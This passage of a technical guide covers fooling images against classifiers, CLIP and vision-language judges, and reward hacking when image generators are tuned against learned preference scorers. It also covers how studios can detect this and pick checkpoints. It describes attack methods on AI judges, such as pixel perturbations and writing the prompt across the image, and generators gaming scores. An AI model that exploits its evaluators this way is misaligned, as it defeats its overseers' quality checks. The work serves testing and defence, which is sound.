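The third search, gradient ascent, ran until confidence reached 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a Gaussian prior made them more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%.

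Many of the CPPN images repeated a single element. The encoding alone could have caused this, so the researchers erased some of the copies by hand and scored the images again. In many cases confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising the score. A studio whose scorer behaves the same way should check for surplus flowers and windows in images made after tuning.

The study also tested whether images evolved to fool one network fooled another. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 62.8% of the images evolved for one copy and 65.9% of those evolved for the other. Both copies gave that label with at least 99% confidence for only 5.0% and 7.2% of the images. Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those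 evolved for AlexNet. Much of each image's score therefore came from quirks of one network, but a sizeable minority of the images exploited something both networks had learned. Those images are more troublesome for a studio, because a held-out scorer with similar training may also score them highly.

### How much the search budget matters

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments and found that AlexNet's 21.59% mostly reflected how long the search ran, rather than partial resistance to noise. They added two newer classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and a much simpler search. It starts from a black canvas, sets one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random number, and keeps the change if confidence rises. The table gives median confidence in percent, with the number of images scored per class at the top of each column.

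| Network | Patterns, 2,000 | Pixels, 8,000 | Patterns, 50,000 | Pixels, 50,000 | Sparse dots, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8 | 25.9 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 28.7 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 98.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

The pixel search on AlexNet went from 25.9% after 8,000 tries to 99.9% after about six times as many. A tester who had stopped at 8,000 would have concluded that the network was fairly safe from static.

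The table also supports using several searches, because the results on one network don't show which search is most effective on another. With 50,000 tries, both older methods reached only about 80% on ResNet-50, while the sparse search reached 98% and changed only about 1% of the pixels. The original pattern search beat the original pixel search on AlexNet but lost to it on ViT-B/16.

### One image for ten captions

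A classifier has a fixed list of labels, whereas most scorers must handle any prompt. The closest well-studied case is CLIP, on which several of those scorers are built. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for a single image that CLIP would match to many unrelated captions at once. For captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and similarity $s$, they minimized

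$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{k}\, s(x, c_k).$$

The loss depends only on the caption that the image currently matches worst, so each gradient step improves the weakest match. With a loss averaged over all the captions, the search could have produced an image that matched a few captions well and the rest poorly.

This objective resembles generator tuning more closely than the one-class searches do, because it targets a single exploit that works on every caption, and tuning probably favours exploits of that kind. A studio could use its own prompts as the captions.

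Freiberger and colleagues first used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks as captions. CLIP gave the real artworks similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. Mismatched pairs scored at most 0.20, and a random noise image scored between 0.12 and 0.18. They then made one fooling image with each of three searches. Later they repeated this on a slightly different CLIP model, with 25 ImageNet classes as captions.

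| Search | Starting point | Gradients | Similarity to the ten titles | Real photographs outscored, 25 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free change of all pixels | Random image | Yes | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% |
| Small change to a picture | Existing picture | Yes | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% |
| Search through an image decoder | Random code | No | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% |

The first search needed 1,000 steps. Its image looks like noise but scores far higher on "Mona Lisa" than the painting itself does. It scores equally high on the other nine titles. The second search changed each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. The result still resembles the original picture, with some visible artifacts. A limit of 10 or less gave poor results.

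The three images also scored well on the 975 ImageNet classes they weren't aimed at, where they outscored between 74% and 89% of the real photographs on average. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to related meanings, since ImageNet contains many similar animals and objects. Consistent with this, images aimed at half of the terms for dogs or vegetables scored nearly as well on the other half. But such high scores on so many classes suggest that the images also have some feature that raises their similarity to captions in general.

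### The modality gap

Cosine similarity can go up to 1, but even a well-matched photograph and caption reach only about 0.3 in CLIP. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. Training does not have to close this gap, because a matched pair only needs to score above the mismatched pairs in its batch. This leaves much of the range between 0.3 and 1 unused. Freiberger and colleagues hypothesized that unnatural images can reach scores in this range that real images cannot, which would explain how a meaningless image can outscore the Mona Lisa.

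A short calculation shows what an image needs in order to match many captions. Let $g$ be the image's embedding and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ those of the captions, all of length 1, and let $\rho$ be the average cosine similarity between two different captions. The lowest similarity cannot exceed the average, and the average is largest when $g$ points along the mean of the captions. So

$$\min_k\, g\cdot f_k \;\le\; \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_k f_k\Big\| = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

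For ten captions with nothing in common, $\rho=0$ and the limit is 0.316. No image could have reached 0.54 on all ten titles unless the titles' embeddings had an average similarity of at least 0.21. The fooling image's score therefore depends on a component that the caption embeddings share, and the image can score higher by matching that component without depicting any of the artworks.

Freiberger and colleagues tested the link between fooling images and the gap by moving CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages. CLIP stayed about as accurate on ordinary images. The fooling images made before this change had outscored at least 97.9% of the photographs, but now outscored between 1.3% and 3.2% of them.

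A new search still found images that fool the altered model. They outscored 63.2% of the photographs when pixels could change freely, 44.6% when only small changes to a picture were allowed, and 38.6% when the images were made through the decoder. So the gap explains a good part of the weakness, but an altered CLIP still has plenty of exploits. A studio that changes its scorer has to repeat the search from the beginning, because old fooling images will make almost any change look like a success.

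The gap may carry over to PickScore and HPSv2, which are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. It applies less directly to ImageReward and HPSv3, which combine text and image before computing the score. But ImageReward's backbone, BLIP, was also vulnerable when Freiberger and colleagues attacked it as an image-text matcher.

### Does searching through a decoder help?

In their third experiment, Freiberger and colleagues searched the compressed inputs to Stable Diffusion's decoder, each made up of 7,056 numbers for their images. They used CMA-ES, a gradient-free method, to generate about 31 candidates per round for 18,000 rounds, so CLIP scored more than half a million images. The final score was still only 0.32 to 0.38.

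Freiberger and colleagues name both the narrower search space and the lack of gradients as explanations for this result. Developers trained the decoder on real pictures, which might have kept the search close to them. A gradient search through the decoder would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

The choice of optimizer can matter a great deal. *Paint by Word* (2021) compared two optimizers on the same generator, a StyleGAN2 trained on birds, with CLIP as the scorer. Gradient search found images with strong scores but many obviously synthetic artifacts. Given the same amount of time, CMA-ES found more realistic birds, though it might not reach scores as extreme. The decoder search's lower score may also come largely from its weaker optimizer.

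The images that CMA-ES found through the decoder are also evidence against relying on it as a safeguard. They were unrecognisable to people but scored about as high as the real artworks or higher. A decoder turns codes into pixels, and most codes do not correspond to a sensible picture. A full generator restricts the search further because it also determines which codes are likely.

### Nearly blank images

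In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the sparse-dot search to the networks that turn images into embeddings. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they started from a white canvas and tried 50,000 changes, each to a single colour value, keeping those that raised the image's similarity to the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The finished images differed from the blank canvas in about 0.3% of their colour values and looked like white paper with a few coloured specks.

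These images had a mean similarity of 0.331 to their targets on an open version of CLIP, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class. The target ranked first among the 1,000 class names in 94.1% of cases. As a control, the researchers scattered the same number of random specks. The control images had a mean similarity of 0.138, lower than the 0.176 of the empty canvas, and the target ranked first no more often than expected by chance.

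The result depended heavily on the starting canvas. The search put the target first in 35.3% of cases from a black canvas, but in only 0.1% from random noise, which is chance level. A tester who had started only from noise would have passed this CLIP model. Gradient searches don't have the same trouble, since Freiberger and colleagues also started from a random image and succeeded, so the failure comes from combining this search with a noise start.

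The same method worked on DINOv3, a network trained on images without captions. The target was the average embedding of a class's photographs, and after the search it ranked first in 85.8% of cases. DINOv3 has no text embeddings and so no gap between text and image, so the method's success there is further evidence that closing the gap cannot remove every exploit.

These exploits are fragile. When images made for one encoder were tested on another, the second encoder ranked the target first in only 0.2% to 1.1% of cases, even when both were versions of CLIP. In a sample of 64 targets, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate on CLIP from 93.8% to 14.1%, and trimming the edges of the image cut it to 4.7%. CPPN patterns carried over between networks much more often in 2014, so broad, regular patterns may be better for finding faults that several scorers share. The comparison is loose,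 though, because the networks and tasks differ.

The whole run of 1,000 targets took 2.4 hours on one GPU, so running time is not a good reason to skip the test. A preference scorer built on a large vision-language model would take longer per image, but a studio needs only dozens of prompts.

### Tests on preference scorers and quality metrics

Few published studies test preference scorers with fooling images. None appears to have started from a blank or random image, searched for images that PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward or HPSv3 scores highly, and had people judge the results. The available studies each cover only part of this procedure.

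*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) comes close to such a test. It describes searching over a generator's starting noise for images with a higher aesthetic score, using prompts that name animals. Without regularization to keep the noise similar to an ordinary random draw, the aesthetic score rose while two held-out scorers, ImageReward and HPSv2, fell steadily. The held-out scorers serve as a proxy for human judgment. Part of their fall may reflect a poorer match to the prompt, which both also measure.

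Most other work makes small changes to existing images. In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction* (2017), invisible changes raised an aesthetic predictor's mean rating by up to a point or more on most photographs. For metrics of technical image quality, *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes one fixed noise pattern that increases the score of any image it is added to. This is worrying for tuning, because a generator could in principle learn to add such a pattern to every image. *SEGA* (2025) attacks the same kind of metric without access to its internals. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) attacks ImageReward and a CLIP-based preference model, but by corrupting their training data, so it provides little evidence about exploits in a scorer trained on clean data.

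Vision-language models that answer questions about an image have had more attention. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed the pixel values of 750 generated images by at most 8 out of 255. Their strongest attack raised the average VQAScore from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100 with LLaVA-1.5, and from 75.4 to 89.0 with Qwen2.5-VL. Random noise hardly changed either score and blur lowered both, so a studio that tests its scorer only with ordinary image damage will be falsely reassured.

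The attack's effect also depended on how the model was asked for a score. When LLaVA-1.5 had to write out a rating instead, the same attack raised one such score only from 89.2 to 89.9. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the score started high and the corresponding score with Qwen2.5-VL rose from 82.0 to 93.2.

Some exploits need no optimization. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) edited 500 generated images using hand-made rules and asked eight vision-language models how well each image matched its prompt. Writing the prompt across the image raised every model's average score in every image category. For animals, LLaVA-1.5's average rose from 0.83 to 1.74, and GPT-4.1's from 1.17 to 1.24. Drawing boxes around the objects in indoor scenes raised GPT-4o's average from 1.14 to 2.05. Brightening the image or adding a black border also often raised scores.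 Larger models were not consistently more resistant to these edits.

These pictures still show what they showed before, so they aren't fooling images. They belong in the test anyway because they take only minutes to make, and a generator tuned against such a judge might learn to add captions, since modern generators can write legible text.

### What a pass leaves open

If the studio's scorer passes all of these tests, the studio knows only that the searches it ran, with the starting images and budget it chose, found no fooling images. AlexNet's static and CLIP's noisy canvas both show that this can be weak evidence of robustness, and a tuning run may score far more images than the test did.

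Passing this test is also only weak evidence that a scorer is reliable on images close to the generator's own. Searches that start from a blank canvas or noise mostly explore pictures that no generator makes, whereas tuning starts from ordinary pictures of meadows. The first exploit found in tuning may be slightly stronger colour, which a search misses if it goes straight to static. Searching over the generator's starting noise tests these nearby images better, but it can only find images that the generator can produce before tuning.

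A search for higher scores won't reveal every kind of damage that a scorer fails to penalise. HPS, for example, hardly penalises extra limbs, but adding a third arm doesn't raise the score either, so the search won't expose the problem. To find such failures, the studio has to damage good pictures deliberately and check whether the score drops.

Nearly every network that researchers have attacked in this way has failed, so failing the test is less alarming than it sounds. A text-to-image generator probably wouldn't learn to draw white paper with a few hundred tuned specks, and resizing the image would remove most of the specks' effect on the score. When choosing between two scorers, the studio learns more by testing both with the same search budget and restrictions, then tightening the restrictions until the search no longer finds images that outscore the real pictures. A scorer that fails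 only when the search can change every pixel freely is a safer training target than one that fails even on images from the studio's own generator.

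## What happens when a generator is trained against a scorer, and when to stop

Finished training runs are a better guide to which exploits a generator will find in training than a search for fooling images, which can't predict them. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO and tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several rewards. Training ended badly with two of them.

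The first reward was the size of the image file after JPEG compression. JPEG needs more bytes for fine detail than for smooth areas, so the generator added sharp edges and high-frequency noise to its pictures of animals. Eventually the animals disappeared and only noise remained. This happened because the reward didn't require the picture to show an animal. File size is an exact measurement, so no network error was involved.

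The other reward did depend on a fallible network. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator began to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Hwang and colleagues later produced the same effect by manually writing prompts across finished images, so a few minutes of testing with edited pictures might have exposed this exploit before training.

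Black and colleagues also trained on four prompts, with ImageReward as the scorer and the LAION aesthetic predictor as a held-out scorer. The pictures still looked good after 20,000 scored images. Within 25,000 images, or just under a hundred rounds of training, the held-out score had begun to fall for only one prompt, "four wolves in the park". Averaging over the four prompts could have hidden the drop.

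### Sameness, colour and darkness

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT and used it to raise the LAION aesthetic score of the same generator, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but later the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring picture again and again. The LAION predictor rates each picture separately, so repeating a high-scoring picture does not lower the generator's score.

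DRaFT raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, so a number of steps that is safe with one method may be too many with another.

With HPSv2 as the scorer, DRaFT made the animals more colourful and less photographic. Hong and colleagues saw over-saturated colours when they tuned Janus-Pro against HPS with reinforcement learning. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports them too, in FLUX.1-dev tuned with Flow-GRPO. The three generators are quite different, and only DRaFT used the scorer's gradient, so the colour almost certainly comes from the scorer.

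Training against other scorers produces different flaws. When Wang and colleagues replaced HPSv2 with UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates images, the pictures became unnaturally dark while the score kept rising. In *GARDO*, the reward came from a program that reads text in images, and the prompts asked for things like a shop front with a given word on it. Flow-GRPO produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds, which makes sense if the program checks only the lettering.

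Selecting images with ImageReward can narrow the style of the output even without training. *Flash-BoN* (2026) describes best-of-$n$ selection with several scorers. When ImageReward was the selector, the average ImageReward score of the chosen images rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, then stayed flat for the rest of the 300-second budget. The chosen images tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt was. Images chosen by HPSv3 or VQAScore were more varied but reached only about 0.65 and 0.59 on ImageReward, respectively.

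Training can continue after the real improvements have run out. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way Flow-GRPO turns scores into advantages, which includes dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four images of a meadow score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the images are almost equally good and score 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 and 0.313, the advantages are the same. The generator is pushed just as hard, although the differences may now be only noise in the scorer or a slight bias toward orange. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. Because of it, a Flow-GRPO run won't slow down by itself when there is nothing useful left to learn. It can't explain what happened with DRaFT, which doesn't normalize scores in this way.

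### The single-scorer runs on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues compared scorers most directly. They trained Janus-Pro separately against HPS, Grounding DINO, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Each run lasted three epochs, about 3,000 steps, but they plotted the HPS run only up to its collapse after step 1,200.

They followed eight metrics through each run. Training against HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score, while the detector and ORM scores fell. Training against the detector or ORM raised the target score and lowered the measures of preference, aesthetics and image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. The loud colours under HPS and the bare scenes under the detector and ORM fit these results.

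Distorted structure appeared under every scorer. Besides the bent rackets and extra limbs, one image merged a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues built a separate scorer for such artifacts and report that its score did not rise meaningfully in any run, so training failed to remove the distortions. Training may not have caused all of them, though. The smaller Janus-Pro is a weak generator, so some may have been there from the start.

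Realism went up in all three runs of the 1-billion-parameter model on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for consistency, realism and aesthetic quality. This seems to contradict the whole account. Results for the 7-billion-parameter version were mixed.

| Trained against | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference model) | 0.3550 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 |
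| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5170 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5800 |

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o misses some of the artifacts. It probably detects others, because realism in the small model's HPS run rose further, to 0.5760, when Hong and colleagues added their artifact scorer to the reward. But the addition also toned down the colours, which could explain the rise instead.

A better explanation is that the small model started out so poor that training improved its pictures overall, even though it also learned exploits. The larger model had less room to improve, and HPS training lowered its realism while raising its aesthetic rating from 0.5528 to 0.6530. If so, the small model's HPS run contains reward hacking, while the larger model's has reached overoptimization, at least by GPT-4o's ratings.

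The table also compares the reference model with only one later point in each run. If realism had climbed to 0.50 and then fallen back to 0.45, the table would look the same. A studio that checks only whether its tuned generator beats the original can train past the best checkpoint without noticing.

### Training on human preference alone

These scorers may have been too small, or trained on too few comparisons. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a larger scorer on far more comparisons. It has a 27-billion-parameter backbone and learned from about 5 million votes on Arena, a website where users compare images from two unnamed generators and vote for one. The votes covered more than 100 generators. Several of the researchers work for the company behind Arena.

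They then tuned FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, against this scorer alone and, in a separate run, against PickScore alone. They used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that needs no gradient from the scorer. Each run made 150 updates of 1,152 images. To measure quality, they had the vision-language model Gemini 3.5 Flash compare images from the tuned and untuned generators on 1,000 prompts, then repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a split verdict counted as half a win.

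In both runs the score kept rising, while quality soon levelled off and then fell. The table gives the win rate of each run's best checkpoint against the untuned generator, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Generator | Scorer | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena scorer | 50.7% (48.0–53.3) | 41.7% (39.4–44.1) |
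| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% (43.4–48.7) | 51.7% (49.2–54.1) |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena scorer | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

The Ideogram 4 runs also included a reward for correct lettering, because Ban and colleagues found that tuning damaged this generator's text. Even so, Ideogram 4 lost far more than FLUX.2-dev did. It was the stronger generator before tuning, by about 71 points on Arena's rating scale. Similarly, HPS training hurt only the better of the two sizes of Janus-Pro. It is reasonable to expect less benefit and earlier damage when the starting generator is already good, though this is based on only two cases, and the settings for Ideogram 4 differed in other ways too.

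On FLUX.2-dev, faithfulness to the prompt declined most. In both runs, Gemini preferred the untuned generator on this criterion, by a margin that grew during training. But overall visual quality stayed level or improved in the run with the Arena scorer. Ban and colleagues suggest that a single preference score lets better looks offset a missing object. Looks are probably also easier to improve, because warmer light suits nearly any prompt, while a teapot matters only for prompts that mention one.

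Ban and colleagues also examined 205 failures from a later model, which they had trained on the Arena scorer together with checklists about the content of each prompt. Two faults recurred. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, for example on a napkin, and it drifted towards photographs when the prompt named another style. A prompt asking for the style of Elsa Beskow, a storybook illustrator, produced something close to a film still. Because the checklists did not remove every exploit, they added detectors that could veto part of the reward, which is one way of combining scorers.

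### Overoptimization curves

If quality rose and fell along a known curve, a developer could measure the start of the curve and predict the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found such curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label comparisons, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

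They expressed the distance from the reference model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-$n$ selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.

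Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-$n$ selection at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Both curves are flat near the peak, so a developer who overshoots a little loses little.

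Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula before they had any data beyond a divergence of 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and it then predicted the results at larger divergences. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so 6 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 1,100 samples. The reinforcement learning formula has a known defect: its slope is infinite at $d=0$. They tried replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$, which fixes the slope but extrapolates much worse.

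Nobody appears to have published a fit of these formulas to an image generator. One obstacle is that the divergence between two diffusion models' output distributions is hard to compute. Another is the lack of a gold scorer that anyone would trust on strange images.

Best-of-$n$ selection avoids the first obstacle, since $n$ determines the divergence. It also doesn't need a new batch of images for each $n$. Generate $m$ images for a prompt, sort them by score from lowest to highest, and let $u_{(i)}$ be the true quality of the $i$-th. The expected quality of the best of $n$ random picks is then

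$$\sum_{i=n}^{m} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\; u_{(i)},$$

because the fraction is the probability that image $i$ has the highest score among the $n$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of average over subsets, with 8,192 responses to each prompt. A studio could have people rate a few dozen images per prompt, mostly high-scoring ones, and see whether the curve bends down. A bend would be a clear warning. A curve that keeps rising would mean less, as tuning can produce images that the untuned generator would practically never make.

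In the newer work, the peak gold gain also depended on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. It fitted $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ for $M$ between 600 and 300,000, both for best-of-$n$ selection and for the exact tilted distribution that training with a KL penalty aims for.

In the nearest equivalent for images, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with versions of the Arena scorer that had seen different numbers of votes, always together with their checklists. The best win rate was 53.7% with about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set of about 5.6 million. A line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of votes, drawn through the two end points gives 57.8% and 60.5% for the middle two. This fits roughly, but so would almost any curve that flattens out. More votes appear to raise the win rate by a few percentage points for each tenfold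 increase.

### Why a held-out scorer can share the fault

Without a curve to rely on, developers watch for the training score to diverge from an independent measure of quality. That measure is usually a held-out scorer, which can miss a decline in quality, as happened in the HPSv2 run on FLUX.1-dev. Wang and colleagues checked the run with three held-out scorers, and all three scores rose: PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, and the LAION aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. But the images were over-saturated, and the generator's score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 on UniGenBench, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check individual details of the prompt. The largest loss was on prompts that ask for a particular style (83.9 to 75.2).

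PickScore and the LAION predictor share HPSv2's CLIP backbone, so their agreement with it isn't surprising. ImageReward has a different backbone, and its score rose too. Checking with a different backbone guards against quirks of the image encoder, but not against a preference that every scorer learned from its annotators, such as a liking for vivid colour.

The UnifiedReward run is even more worrying. The images became unnaturally dark, yet all three held-out scorers gave higher scores again, and UniGenBench rose to 63.6. No learned measure in the study revealed the drift, but average brightness would have shown it immediately. Brightness, colour saturation and JPEG file size are easy to plot for every checkpoint next to the same figures for the untuned generator. They don't measure whether a change is good, but they involve no learned preferences that the scorer could share.

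Tests of prompt-following have a similar problem. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared a single image from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with Flow-GRPO against the best of 16 images from the untuned model, as picked by a vision-language model. The reward for tuning was the GenEval object detector. When people judged correctness blind, the tuned model was ahead by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another.

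In the first check, an automatic judge based on a different detector measured almost twice the gap that people saw. It was not used in training, but it missed more correct images from the untuned model than from the tuned one. A judge based on a vision-language model found no gap. It accepted too many of the picker's mistakes, even though it came from a different model family than the picker. So a developer who tuned against one detector and checked with another would have overestimated the benefit.

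Agreement between scorers is also a doubtful basis for choosing a training target. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) recommends HPSv2 and PickScore over ImageReward for optimizing the starting noise, because gains on those two carry over to other scorers more often. But HPSv2 and PickScore may agree partly because they share a backbone. ImageReward, which has a different one, rated the ordinary baseline image higher than the optimized one more than half the time.

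A useful set of held-out measures therefore differs from the training scorer in several ways. For a generator tuned on HPSv2, a reasonable set would be a detector for the requested objects, a vision-language model that answers questions about the prompt, ImageReward, and the plain colour statistics. Some research on language models goes further. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, only for evaluation, a panel of three judges from different companies, and counts a requirement as met only if all three agree. This removes many errors made by individual judges, but not errors that all three make.

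### Choosing the checkpoint

Black and colleagues chose their checkpoints by hand, taking the last one before the images began to deteriorate. That method is still sensible for a small studio if it checks often enough. Ban and colleagues evaluated their runs every 30 updates, and the PickScore run on FLUX.2-dev was already losing to the untuned generator at the first check, so they would have missed any better version it produced before then.

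*Rubric Dropout* (2026) presents a method for language models, with a monitoring routine that would also suit images. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same outputs, on prompts unlike those used in training. The routine tracks the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of requirements that only the training judge marks as met. For a studio that tunes with yes-or-no questions, this share is easier to interpret than a difference between two arbitrary scales. If it climbs from 5% to 15%, someone can check the images and questions involved.

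Preference scores need a different treatment because their scales don't match. *GARDO* compares ranks within a batch. Let $w(r(x))$ be the share of the other images that image $x$ beats on scorer $r$. With a training scorer $r$ and $K$ held-out scorers $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the disagreement is

$$U(x) = w(r(x)) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w(r_k(x)).$$

A meadow image that beats 95% of its batch on the training scorer but only 30% and 40% on two others gets 0.60, which is the first figure minus the average of the other two. *GARDO* uses this number to choose which images receive a KL penalty, but it works just as well for choosing which ones a person should look at first. An exploit that affects one image in fifty barely moves a batch average, but the affected image would be near the top of a list sorted by this number. An exploit that has spread to every image would not stand out, because ranks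 within a batch don't reflect a shift of the whole batch. The studio can catch that by mixing in images from the untuned generator.

None of these measures detects a loss of variety, since they all judge images singly. One simple check is to make $n$ images for a prompt from different starting noises, embed them with a network that isn't part of the scorer, and average their cosine similarities:

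$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(g_i, g_j).$$

A value well above the untuned generator's means that the pictures are becoming alike. Computing the same average across different prompts is also useful, because a generator may give meadows and teapots the same style while still varying the pictures within each subject. People also miss this problem if they see only one image from each model, so some comparisons should show them small grids.

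Blind human comparison is the best evidence available, provided the sample is large enough. In Han and colleagues' paper, one author judged images for 30 prompts. With 30 comparisons, a 95% interval around an even result extends about 18 percentage points each way, so only a very large difference would be detectable. With 400, it extends about 5 points. Bhatnagar used 398 prompts and three labellers who weren't authors and didn't know the hypotheses. The same labeller judged both images for a prompt, so a strict or generous labeller affected the two models equally. *Z-Reward* (2026) also uses a blind comparison on held-out prompts, in which people confirmed the gains measured by the scorer.

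Vision-language judges are cheaper, but they can be wrong about which run is better. In the FLUX.2-dev runs, Gemini rated the run trained with the Arena scorer above the one trained with PickScore, and GPT-5.4 ranked them the other way round. Ban and colleagues also entered their best combined model on the Arena site, where users' votes placed it 69 points above the untuned generator, which is a win rate of about 60% on the usual Elo scale. For the version trained with the Arena scorer, presumably the one users saw, Gemini had given a win rate of 66% and GPT-5.4 had given 57%. The prompts and opponents differed, so this is only a rough calibration, but it suggests that a lead of two or three percentage points from one such judge isn't enough to choose between runs.

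Choosing the best of several checkpoints also biases its measured win rate upward. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.35 points, about the precision of the FLUX.2-dev results. If the errors were independent, the highest of the five rates would be about 1.6 points too high on average. Testing all checkpoints on the same prompts correlates their errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it could still account for the 0.7 points by which the Arena scorer's run beat the untuned generator.

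The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its quality on another. Ban and colleagues did this with 791 prompts from a public benchmark. Their best combined model fell from 66.0% to 60.1%, while the preference-only run with the Arena scorer rose from 50.7% to 52.7%. Selection bias can't explain changes in both directions. Ban and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to simpler prompts, which leave less room to improve at following instructions. A studio should draw its final set from the requests it expects, and keep those prompts out of both training and checkpoint selection.

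So the studio should save a checkpoint every few updates and plot the held-out measures during training. If any of them starts to fall, or variety drops, it should stop and have people compare the checkpoints around that point with one another and with the untuned generator. The overall average isn't enough, because some prompts can get worse while others are still improving, as in the four wolves example.

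Early stopping can only find the best point on the path that training has taken. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* makes this criticism of the method, which prevents the collapse but leaves its cause in place. In the meadow example, the best stopping point raised mean quality only from 0.097 to 0.121. If the scorer had rated the neon artifacts at −3, as people did, the studio could have kept tuning to $\beta = 0.5$ and reached a mean quality of 0.45.

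## Working out from an exploit what the scorer responds to

Before a studio can correct its scorer's rating of neon meadows, it has to find out which of their features raise the score. Tuning changes many things together, so although saturated colour is the obvious candidate, the neon meadows may also be brighter, sharper, yellower and emptier than the old ones. Comparing tuned images with untuned ones can't show which of these differences affect the score.

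### Testing one feature at a time

Editing can separate them. The studio names the feature it suspects, takes ordinary images such as photographs and the untuned generator's output, and changes only that feature. For an image $x_i$ with prompt $c_i$ and a more saturated copy $x_i'$, the effect on the score is

$$\delta_i = r(x_i', c_i) - r(x_i, c_i).$$

A learned scorer's scale is arbitrary, so the average effect has to be compared with something. A convenient unit is the standard deviation of the scores when the untuned generator answers one prompt from many starting noises. Suppose tuning raised the mean score by two of these standard deviations, and raising the untuned images' saturation to the tuned level adds half of one. Saturation then explains about a quarter of the gain. The studio should also lower the tuned images' saturation to its old level. If that removes far more than a quarter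 of the gain, the features interact, and strong colour may raise the score only in images with, for example, an empty sky.

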